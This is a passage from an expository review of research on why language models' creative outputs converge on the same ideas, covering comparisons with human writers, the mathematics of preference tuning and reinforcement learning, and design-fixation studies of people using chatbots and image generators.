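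This corrects the two-cluster picture, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. The effective number for the new answers is 6.2, and most of that variety comes from a few models that, when asked for one metaphor, list several and let the user choose. In the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85% and the effective number falls to 1.9. For the original answers, the effective number is 7.1, but it drops to about 2 without one model that wrote long brainstorming lists.

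A list is still useful to someone who reads all of it. It also shows that models can produce the rarer metaphors, just as they can produce rhymes they hardly ever use. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request made the answers more varied on embedding measures, so they reject Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the remedy has to come from training.

Time was also a topic where repetition was easy to find. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same request with 11 other topics and had Claude Fable 5 assign one core idea to each of 100 answers per topic. They did this twice with different samples. The table shows the averages for four of the topics.

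| Topic | Share of answers with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 72% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68% | 1.6 |
| Love | 41% | 3.3 |
| Nature | 23% | 4.9 |

The share for time is lower than the river's 80.5% partly because each answer could have only one label here. The effective numbers leave out any idea with fewer than ten answers, so they understate the variety. Even so, metaphors about nature were far less repetitive than a reader would expect from the time example alone.

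### How similar are two different ideas?

The more serious objection is to using the similarity between answers to different questions as a baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air have almost nothing in common, so their similarity is bound to be low. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ.

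Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar two answers to the same question are when they express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They separated the ideas in two ways, using clusters of embeddings for 50 questions and Claude Fable 5's labels for 15. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the clusters and 0.70 with the labels, compared with 0.11 for answers to different questions.

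A similarity of 0.8 is only slightly higher than the usual score for two different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded it. Embeddings are a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. Given one pair with the same idea and one pair with different ideas, the same-idea pair would have the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the effect remained. Even with a sampling method meant to add variety, 61% of pairs of answers to the same question in Jiang and colleagues' data had similarity scores above 0.8, roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas.

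But the comparison group behind this remaining gap contains no repeated ideas, so any collection in which some ideas recur would probably exceed it, including one written by people. The gap is good evidence that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people do.

The finding about eight models has a similar problem. If nobody could tell the 25 models apart, 50 answers drawn at random would have come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to one, the result for models with completely separate styles. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that neither extreme is a proper standard. The missing comparison is the number for 25 writers who are known to be diverse.

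### The missing people

Measuring homogenisation requires a matched baseline of comparable work that people made without AI for the same task, so a study of models alone can't do it. *Artificial Hivemind* had no such baseline.

Comparison with human answers matters especially for the time metaphors, because people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. If 80% of people would also choose a river, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if only 20% would, the models are exaggerating it. Even identical answers may mean little, because people asked to complete "as busy as a" will often give the same answer too.

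Schaeffer and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a small pilot in which paid online participants answered three of the prompts. They dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. Researchers who want to know how people write without AI now have to make sure that their participants aren't using it.

Although their papers' titles suggest more disagreement, both teams found that models repeat themselves. For the new models, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same request, almost the same as in the original study, so newer models haven't got rid of the repetition. Jiang and colleagues showed that it occurs across many models and on questions with many good answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues established that the two-cluster picture is wrong and that a score of 0.8 doesn't reliably indicate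 a repeated idea. Neither team measured how much more alike models' answers are than people's.

Jiang and colleagues published a revised version with more cautious claims in October 2026. They now describe two visually prominent regions in the plot rather than two primary clusters, and they acknowledge that their comparison is not a matched baseline. They also grant that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that embedding similarity may not capture every kind of creative variation.

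### Giving people and models the same task

The clearest direct comparison of models with people is *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), in which 22 models and 102 people took three standard creativity tests. The main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different company, so that closely related models wouldn't make the group look more alike.

One test asks for creative uses for an ordinary object, such as a fork or a hammer. Another starts with a word, such as "snow", and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 words. The last asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible. These tests suit the purpose because the answers are short lists, whereas in stories or essays a shared prose style could make different ideas look alike.

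The researchers scored each individual's originality by how much the answers differed from the prompt or from one another. They scored each group's variety by the average difference between two members' answers, calculated as one minus the answers' embedding similarity.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
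| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, and slightly more original on two of the three tests, but as a group they were much less varied on all three. In the test in the last row, the models were better than the people at finding unrelated words, but different models tended to find similar words.

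The form of the answers seems to account for some of the difference on this test, but not all of it. At first the models described each use at greater length than people did, which can inflate similarity. Wenger and Kenett changed the instructions until the lengths were close, and the gap hardly changed. When they counted only one-word answers, the gap shrank by about half but remained substantial, with scores of 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for the people. The gap also appears on the ten-word test, which has a fixed format.

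They also worried that some of the people might have used chatbots, which would make the human group look less varied and understate the gap. As a further check, they compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots became common. The earlier group was slightly more varied on the uses test and slightly less varied on the other two.

Changing the models' instructions increased variety a little. On the uses test, variety rose from 0.459 to 0.576 when the researchers told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. It also rose to 0.492 when the researchers told them to be bland and soulless. Both scores were well below the 0.738 for people.

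Seven is a small number of models, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier. But the result doesn't depend on one set of tests. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combines five datasets from four studies in which people and models produced ideas for the same tasks. The AI ideas were more alike than the people's in all five datasets, but the size of the gap varied widely. In a comparison with GPT-3, average similarity was 0.17 for the people's ideas and 0.19 for the model's. In one with GPT-4, the figures were 0.22 and 0.41. A single figure for how much AI reduces variety would be misleading because the effect depends so much on the task and the model.

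### How many new ideas does the next essay add?

Average similarity also doesn't show how many new ideas each additional text adds as a collection grows. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) call this the diversity growth rate in *Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Creative Diversity*. They measured it in 2,200 college admissions essays by people and GPT-4.

The 100 time metaphors show why the size of the collection matters. Ten entries drawn at random from that pool would contain 2.7 different metaphors on average, compared with 6.7 for a pool of 100 entries spread evenly over ten metaphors. But the full river-heavy pool contains 12 metaphors, two more than the even one. A repetitive source can catch up in a large enough collection because its rare ideas accumulate.

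Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the researchers added essays. The gap persisted when they changed the prompts and the model's settings. *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*, a press article on the team's work, reports that human essays offered up to eight times as many new ideas, which presumably refers to the largest gap.

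An admissions essay is a hard test for a model working alone, because applicants can draw on their families, home towns and memories, while GPT-4 has only the prompt. An applicant who used GPT-4 would probably supply some of those details, so essays people write with a model may be more varied than those it writes by itself.

### The closest comparison so far

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026) compared models' answers with people's answers to the same prompts in several languages. It is the nearest thing to the baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked.

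| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The top figure can't be compared fairly with the bottom one, because nobody asked the same person to answer a prompt repeatedly. Comparing different models with different people is fairer. That gap is about half as large, but the models' answers are still more alike than the people's.

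The figures also suggest that switching models recovers some variety, as do Schaeffer and colleagues' data. Across their 12 metaphor topics, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, and their published scores imply an average of about 0.65 for answers from different models. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table, because similarity depends on the questions and on the program that produces the embeddings.

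In most languages the models' answers were more alike than the people's, which counts against the idea that the repetition is a quirk of English. The exception was Basque, in which the people's answers were more alike. There were only about three human authors to compare with each model, so the direction of the overall difference is more certain than its size.

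## How training concentrates a model on familiar choices

A base model usually gives more varied answers than the assistant developers make from it, so much of the repetition must either arise in post-training or become visible there. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is the people who rate answers, the mathematics of reinforcement learning, or the example answers that models learn to imitate.

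### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the problem to the raters. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more familiar one, a tendency called typicality bias. Preference tuning can turn a slight bias in the raters into a strong one in the model.

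The first step in preference tuning is to turn raters' choices into a reward, a number that predicts how much they would like an answer. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward has two parts:

reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

The base probability is the chance that the base model would give that answer, used as a measure of how familiar the answer is. α (alpha) is the strength of the bias, and it would be zero if raters cared only about quality.

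Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ base probability) over the new model's answers. Developers include this penalty to stop the model drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, and β (beta) sets how strong it is. The best possible solution has a known form, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

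new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The reward already contains the logarithm of the base probability, so the base probability now enters twice: once directly, and once through the reward, as (base probability)^(α ÷ β). Multiplying the two gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. That leaves only the power γ (gamma), which is greater than 1 whenever raters have any bias towards the familiar. The most common answer then becomes more likely, and the others together become less likely.

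Suppose a base model asked for a metaphor for time chooses a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a staircase in 20%, and that all three are equally good. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, so training cubes each share and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, so the trained model chooses the river in 78% of its answers, the thief in 17% and the staircase in 5%.

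| γ | River | Thief | Staircase | Chance that two users get the same metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and training builds it into the model. A rarer answer can still become as likely as a common one if it is sufficiently better. If β is 0.1 in this example, the staircase needs a quality score about 0.27 higher than the river's, compared with 0.09 higher without the raters' bias.

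Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores, then calculated how likely each answer was under two base models. α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. When one answer was more familiar by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its chance of getting the higher helpfulness score rose from 50% to about 59%.

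That is good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but some of this preference may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more predictable one may be easier to use. Readers also don't look for helpfulness in a poem. The 0.57 figure can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

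In four other preference datasets, where the answers were not matched on correctness, the preferred answer had the higher probability under a base model about 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of these datasets, so AI judges may favor more probable answers, as people do.

### Concentration without biased raters

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for the best possible solution but assume nothing about raters' tastes. They show that perfectly successful training would often still leave a model with one dominant answer.

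One reason is that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the base model, the formula makes the one with the higher reward e^(difference in reward ÷ β) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β. At that value, a difference in reward of 0.1 makes the better answer e^100, or more than 10^43, times as likely, so the model would almost never produce the other.

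The other reason applies when answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a maths problem usually do. Their rewards cancel out, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution was 15 times rarer than another, it remains 15 times rarer.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model to reply with either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of β. In all but one of the runs, the trained model gave only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. This is a stronger concentration than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s.

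*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the ideal result of training as the base model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their old proportions. A real model may be unable to match it exactly, and if the KL penalty for departing from the base model is weak, training pushes the model towards a few reliably valid answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. If 1 and 2 are both right answers, a model that always replies 1 gets the same reward as one that alternates, so the reward provides no incentive to keep replying 2.

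The same mathematics can make a model almost always produce what only a modest majority prefers. In a hypothetical example, 60% of raters prefer rhymed poems and 40% prefer free verse. The standard way of converting choices into rewards gives rhymed poems a reward that is higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. If the base model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model will rhyme 98% of the time. If β is 1, it will rhyme 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences.

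All this describes where training would end up if it ran to perfection, but developers stop well short of that. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model with a common reinforcement learning method, an embedding-based measure of its variety on a set of creative questions fell only from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct answers barely fell, from 4.01 to 3.96.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human preferences made a model's summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of its responses to general instructions.

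### Where the variety disappears

The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 are public, so researchers can look for the point in training at which its answers become less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model on 15 kinds of task, including stories, summaries, maths and code. They had each version answer each request 16 times and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed.

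All the versions come from one base model. The Think versions reason before they reply, the Instruct versions reply directly, and the RL-Zero versions come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| | Imitation | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
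| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. Raters' tastes and reinforcement learning therefore can't be the main direct causes of the loss in this model. They may still be indirect causes, because the two models that wrote the examples, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had been through their own post-training.

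The RL-Zero result also counts against the idea that reinforcement learning causes the concentration. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and GX-Chen and colleagues' formula predicts the most extreme concentration as the penalty approaches zero. Yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety. Its stories also improved less, winning only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, probably because none of the rewards were for good stories.

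Karouzos and colleagues think the number of teachers explains why Instruct lost less variety than Think during imitation. Instruct's examples came from several sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more teachers, because Instruct's imitation training began with the Think model that had already lost 62%. The second round of examples restored some variety, but that doesn't show how much a model would lose if it learned from many teachers from the start.

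Experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support the idea that a model takes on the variety of whatever it imitates. They trained four models on people's answers to opinion surveys. At first, three of the models were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to give the same answer twice as two people were to agree. With enough human examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and became less so, moving towards the human level.

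They also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of its examples:

gap in collision probability ≤ √(KL divergence of the model from its target)

As a model gets better at imitating its target, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the gap has to shrink with it. A perfect imitator is exactly as varied as its target, which helps if the target is human writing but not if it is the output of two repetitive chatbots. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test stories or poems, which vary much more from person to person than survey answers do.

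Instruct lost 23 points in preference tuning, while Think lost only 4. Olmo's method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's chosen and rejected answers were already too similar for this to change much. Instruct still gave some unusual answers, and the training made them less likely. GPT models judged some of Instruct's pairs, so human taste can't be the whole explanation for its loss.

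The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in stories. The researchers used embeddings to calculate the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts at the same prompt. It fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. But GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, rated both models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge may be biased toward the kind of prose that post-training produces, but a margin that wide probably reflects a real improvement.

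Think's score for variety of words and phrases in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A casual reader could easily miss the loss because the wording became more varied.

Some of the variety that models lose is worth losing because it consists of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one coding test, compared with 57% to 64% in maths and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The rest of the drop came from the model making fewer distinct mistakes. Nobody can do this calculation for stories, because there is no list of wrong ones.

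### How the stories become flatter

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked inside the stories to see what changes. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four different points and had a larger Olmo model write the rest, using the base model and the version from each stage of post-training. They then compared the results with what the authors had written. These are the figures for *The New Yorker*:

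| | Authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style across stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.52 |

The first row measures the rhythm of a story. Li and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far the subject moves from one sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of those jumps by their average. A story that spends five sentences on a kitchen table and then leaps to a funeral ten years earlier would score high. The final model's jumps were slightly larger on average than the human authors', but more alike in size, so its stories moved at a steadier pace.

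The base model is a poor standard for variety because its style varied six times as much as the human writers'. Li and colleagues interpret this as writing in too many directions at once. A model could therefore lose most of its base variety and still be as varied as people, so the losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured don't show how far their models fell below human writers. Li and colleagues did make that comparison for style, and found that the final model had about half the human writers' variety.

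The evidence on emotion is weaker. Li and colleagues write that the final model was further from human writers than the base model was, but their percentages don't support this. The base model overused conflict by 27 percentage points, while the final model underused it by about 12. The two models missed the writers' share of neutral sentences by equal amounts, in opposite directions.

They also compared base and finished versions of three models from other families. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 55–68% of sentences in the base versions to 33–39% in the finished ones, much closer to the 41% in the original stories. Post-training seems to reduce strong emotion generally, but the severe muting may be specific to Olmo. The topic shifts became more even in all three families.

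*New Yorker* stories lost the most conflict, surprise and curiosity because they started furthest from the final model's style. These made up 41% of their sentences, compared with about 26% in the workshop stories and 23% in the StoryStar ones. In the final model's continuations, the shares for all three were within 3.3 percentage points of each other, so the share fell by about 21 points for *The New Yorker* and only 6 or 7 for the others. The smaller drops don't necessarily mean the model was better at continuing amateur stories, since those were closer to its usual style to begin with.

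The model flattened stories from *The New Yorker* most, even though the magazine is known for its demanding editors. This counts against the idea that post-training only does what a good editor does, by cutting melodrama and smoothing out erratic shifts. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat, so the link between these measurements and a reader's boredom is still a guess.

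### Favourites that were there already

The typicality formula only strengthens favourites that the base model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly does this, and that the sameness begins in pretraining.

Researchers trained a Llama base model on about 950 ordinary requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When they then asked for metaphors on those five topics, the model clearly favoured one image for each topic except hope. It is very unlikely to have learned these preferences from the new examples.

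Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic and checked whether the model picked it up. When they added the image the model already used most, it rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When they added its sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. They also tried absurd images, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Even with the same request as in training, the model did not use the sandwich image, and it compared time to a river in 48% of answers.

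Fortier and colleagues point out that many of a model's repeated answers never occur in its post-training examples, so something else must have made those answers likely. Their conclusion that imitation can amplify a favourite but not introduce one is a little too strong, because the sandwich did become a favourite when they repeated the example five to seven times.

They couldn't predict the favourites from how often words occur in the pretraining data. Word frequency doesn't explain the many lighthouse stories either, because lighthouses are rare in that data. Both findings may still be consistent with the formula, because its base probability is the chance of an answer to one particular request, which can be high even if the word is rare in fiction as a whole.

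Fortier and colleagues found that base models also converged on favourite answers when given the right prompt, without further training. Some of a base model's variety may therefore come from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. A base model could continue "Write a metaphor about time" as a worksheet, a forum thread or a poem, whereas an assistant has learned to answer the request.

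Post-training can also make a model favour an unusual choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

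The reward made goblins more common in Nerdy answers, but they also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI also found many goblins among the examples it used for GPT-5.5's imitation training, and explains that a habit can reinforce itself when model-written answers go back into training. Typicality bias can't explain this kind of repetition, because the reward favoured an unusual word.

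### Why models from different companies agree

Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request tend to be alike even when their ideas differ, so some of the agreement needs no special cause. The rest is hard to trace because most companies keep their training details secret. Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes are unclear, but suggest shared data or contamination by text that other models wrote as possible causes.

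*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether chatbots' legal judgments match people's, lists overlapping web data, similar model designs and similar post-training as likely causes of agreement among chatbots. Many developers probably start from the same large collections of web pages, but the study doesn't test whether these collections cause the agreement.

Under the typicality formula, a modest overlap between models could grow. Suppose one company's base model chooses river, thief and staircase 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and another company's chooses them 45%, 35% and 20% of the time. The two models would make the same choice 37% of the time. If post-training raises both sets of probabilities to the power of 3, that figure would rise to 56%, although neither company has copied the other.

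The same process would make models' outputs less alike if their most common choices differed. If the second base model chose the thief 50% of the time and the river 30%, agreement would fall from 34% to 27%. This might be why models tend to write about lighthouses while one family names the keeper Elias and another names her Mara, but nobody has tested the idea.

The evidence that models learn from other companies' models is firmer, at least for one developer. Olmo 3 was trained to imitate examples that include text by models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Reused text can carry a verbal habit from one model to its successor, as happened with the goblins. It is unknown how much of the agreement between companies' models comes from this route.

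Similar raters are another plausible cause. Zhang and colleagues found a bias towards familiar text in every preference dataset they examined, and other developers' raters probably share it. None of these studies compared models with separate web data, teachers and raters, which would be needed to tell the causes apart.

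## How a model's suggestion enters a person's work

The ideas a model suggests most often affect human writing only if people adopt them. Suppose a writer called Nadia asks a chatbot for an idea for a short story about the sea. It suggests one in which Elias, an old lighthouse keeper, gets a letter from a brother he thought had drowned. Nadia likes the letter, so she keeps the plot and renames the keeper Tomas. She decides for herself why the brother stayed away, who else lives on the island and how the two men meet, but each decision has to suit a lighthouse and a lost brother.

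If other writers send similar requests, the magazine may receive several stories like Nadia's, for two possible reasons. One is fixation, the narrowing of a person's ideas after seeing an example. After reading about the lighthouse, Nadia may find it harder to think of a ship's cook or a flooded town. The other is that the writers drew on a shared source. The chatbot gave them all much the same story, though each could still have thought of many others.

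Fixation makes one person's ideas more alike, while a shared source makes different people's ideas more alike, so researchers can tell the two apart by asking each person for several ideas. Suppose two people each list three metaphors for time. If one lists a river, a stream and a flood, and the other lists a thief, a burglar and a pickpocket, each is stuck on one theme, but their lists have nothing in common. If both list a river, a thief and a staircase, neither is stuck, but their lists are identical.

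### From the request to the finished story

Many prompts contain little that is personal to the user. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 20 people the image generator Midjourney to help them design a character for a chatbot. Their 117 prompts averaged 3.5 words, and two-thirds used words from the written brief or terms related to robots. The example drawing supplied with the brief showed a robot. In Anderson, Shah and Kreminski's *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), 31 of 36 participants pasted the researchers' question directly into ChatGPT.

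Anderson and colleagues argue that a vague request leaves most of the creative decisions to the model, which tends to choose likely options. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a story involves ten decisions and the model picks the most likely option for each one 70% of the time. Two writers who leave everything to the model will both get the most likely option for about five of the ten decisions (0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9). If both writers make eight of the decisions themselves and never choose the same option, they will both get the most likely option for only about one of the two decisions left to the model.

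People seldom use a model's whole reply unchanged, but they do accept much of what it suggests. Only one of Anderson and colleagues' participants pasted in a complete ChatGPT answer unedited. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to write opinion essays of about 300 words. For some of the essays, a model offered five ways to continue whenever the writer pressed the Tab key. The writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the model wrote about a third of the text. It also supplied around 40% of the main points in a typical essay, so the writers weren't using it only to finish their sentences.

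Light editing can leave the borrowed idea in place. Someone counting characters named Elias would miss Nadia's story because she changed the name, but someone comparing plots would still notice the similarity.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how early choices carry over into later drafts. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. Another AI model then labelled what each contributor did to the elements of the story. In stories written entirely by AI, 44% of these operations were rewordings. In stories written only by people, contributors cut elements (14% of operations) or changed an element's identity or role (8%) much more often than the AI did. A writer who asks a chatbot to polish a draft may therefore get back much the same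 plot in different words.

In some of the chains, the AI wrote the plan and a person wrote the draft. Li, Hu and colleagues scored variety as one minus the embedding similarity between stories written to the same prompt. Their figures imply a score of about 0.35 for these drafts, compared with 0.53 for stories from the all-human chains and 0.19 for those from the all-AI chains. People wrote every word of the drafts, so the drafts must have lost variety because the writers followed the plans. This doesn't show that the plans limited what the writers could imagine, because the writers had instructions to base the story on the plan.

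### How an example narrows one person's thinking

Researchers studied fixation long before chatbots existed. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked designers for new versions of everyday objects, such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution. According to Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, the two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but those who had seen the picture produced designs more like it and even repeated its faults. Ward, Patterson and colleagues point out that people copy examples in this way even when researchers tell them not to.

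In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tested this with 94 psychology students. The students had 20 minutes to invent toys and another 20 to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. Before each task, about half of them looked at three examples for 90 seconds. All three example toys used a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity, and all three example creatures had four legs, antennae and a tail. The table shows how often these features appeared in the students' own designs.

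| Feature | No examples | After three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 11% | 31% |
| Physical activity | 23% | 39% |
| Electronics | 30% | 35% |
| Antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Tail | 15% | 37% |
| Four legs | 14% | 19% |

The students may have assumed that the researchers wanted something like the examples. To check, Smith and colleagues told some participants in a later experiment to make their designs very different from the examples, but this didn't reduce the copying. Putting 23 minutes of other work between the examples and the task didn't reduce it significantly either.

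In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Smith explains the effect as a by-product of ordinary memory. Retrieving a memory makes it easier to retrieve again and makes other memories harder to retrieve. Suppose ten ideas are equally likely to come to mind, and seeing an example triples the strength of one of them. Its chance of coming up next rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance of each of the others falls from 10% to about 8%. If it does come up, it becomes stronger still. People have little control over this. In one experiment, people who had recently read the word "analogy" had trouble completing A_L_ _GY as "allergy", even after a warning not to think about the words they had read earlier.

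An example can also influence ideas that don't copy it. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed people examples whose shared features suggested hostility. The participants' own creations then included hostile features that weren't in any of the examples. By the same process, even if Nadia deletes the lighthouse, it could still lead her to write a lonely, wistful story.

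These findings do not prove that examples make people less creative. The students in Smith and colleagues' main experiment each invented about three toys and three creatures, whether or not they saw examples. Marsh et al. (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found the same copying in three more experiments but questioned how much it limits people.

The classic experiments also can't fully separate the effect of fixation from that of a shared source, because everyone in the examples group saw the same examples. If each student had seen different creatures, the same amount of copying might have made the collection more varied. Fixation narrows a group's work only when its members fixate on similar things, and a chatbot that gives them all similar suggestions makes this more likely.

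Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested whether an image generator would help people avoid copying an example. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design a picture of a friendly robot and 20 minutes to sketch as many chatbot characters as they could. A third of the participants used Midjourney, a third used Google's image search, and the rest worked unaided. Two raters counted how many of the robot's 14 main features each sketch repeated. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that a typical sketch had about 24% of the features when people worked unaided, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney.

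Midjourney increased fixation only slightly more than a search engine did, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence that Midjourney narrowed each person's range of sketches is weaker. The researchers put the probability at 86%, and the loss of originality was tiny.

People may have copied the example partly because of how they wrote their prompts. People who typed "robot" or copied words from the brief often got robots back, and 44% of all the images showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Sketches also tended to repeat more of the example's features when the images just before them did (a correlation of 0.56). That doesn't prove the images caused the copying, because someone already thinking about robots would both ask for them and draw them.

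Other people avoided copying the example robot but copied the generator's images instead. One participant typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score doesn't capture it, because it counts only the features of the original robot. Another participant started with "dragon", moved on to an Einstein-like robot, and after eight sets of images drew an abstract design unlike the example.

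### Many people, one source

In the study that Youngblood and colleagues describe, Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt. The cards carry advice such as "Turn it upside down". The researchers analysed ideas from 33 participants, who each answered two questions with each tool, and compared the ideas both within and between users. One question was how to make a stuffed toy more fun, and another was what would happen if fog hid everything about people except their feet. Participants had eight minutes for each question and produced 1,271 ideas in total.

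The researchers used embeddings to measure how far the ideas were from an average.

| Average distance | ChatGPT | Cards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the average of everyone's ideas | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| From the average of the person's own other ideas | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

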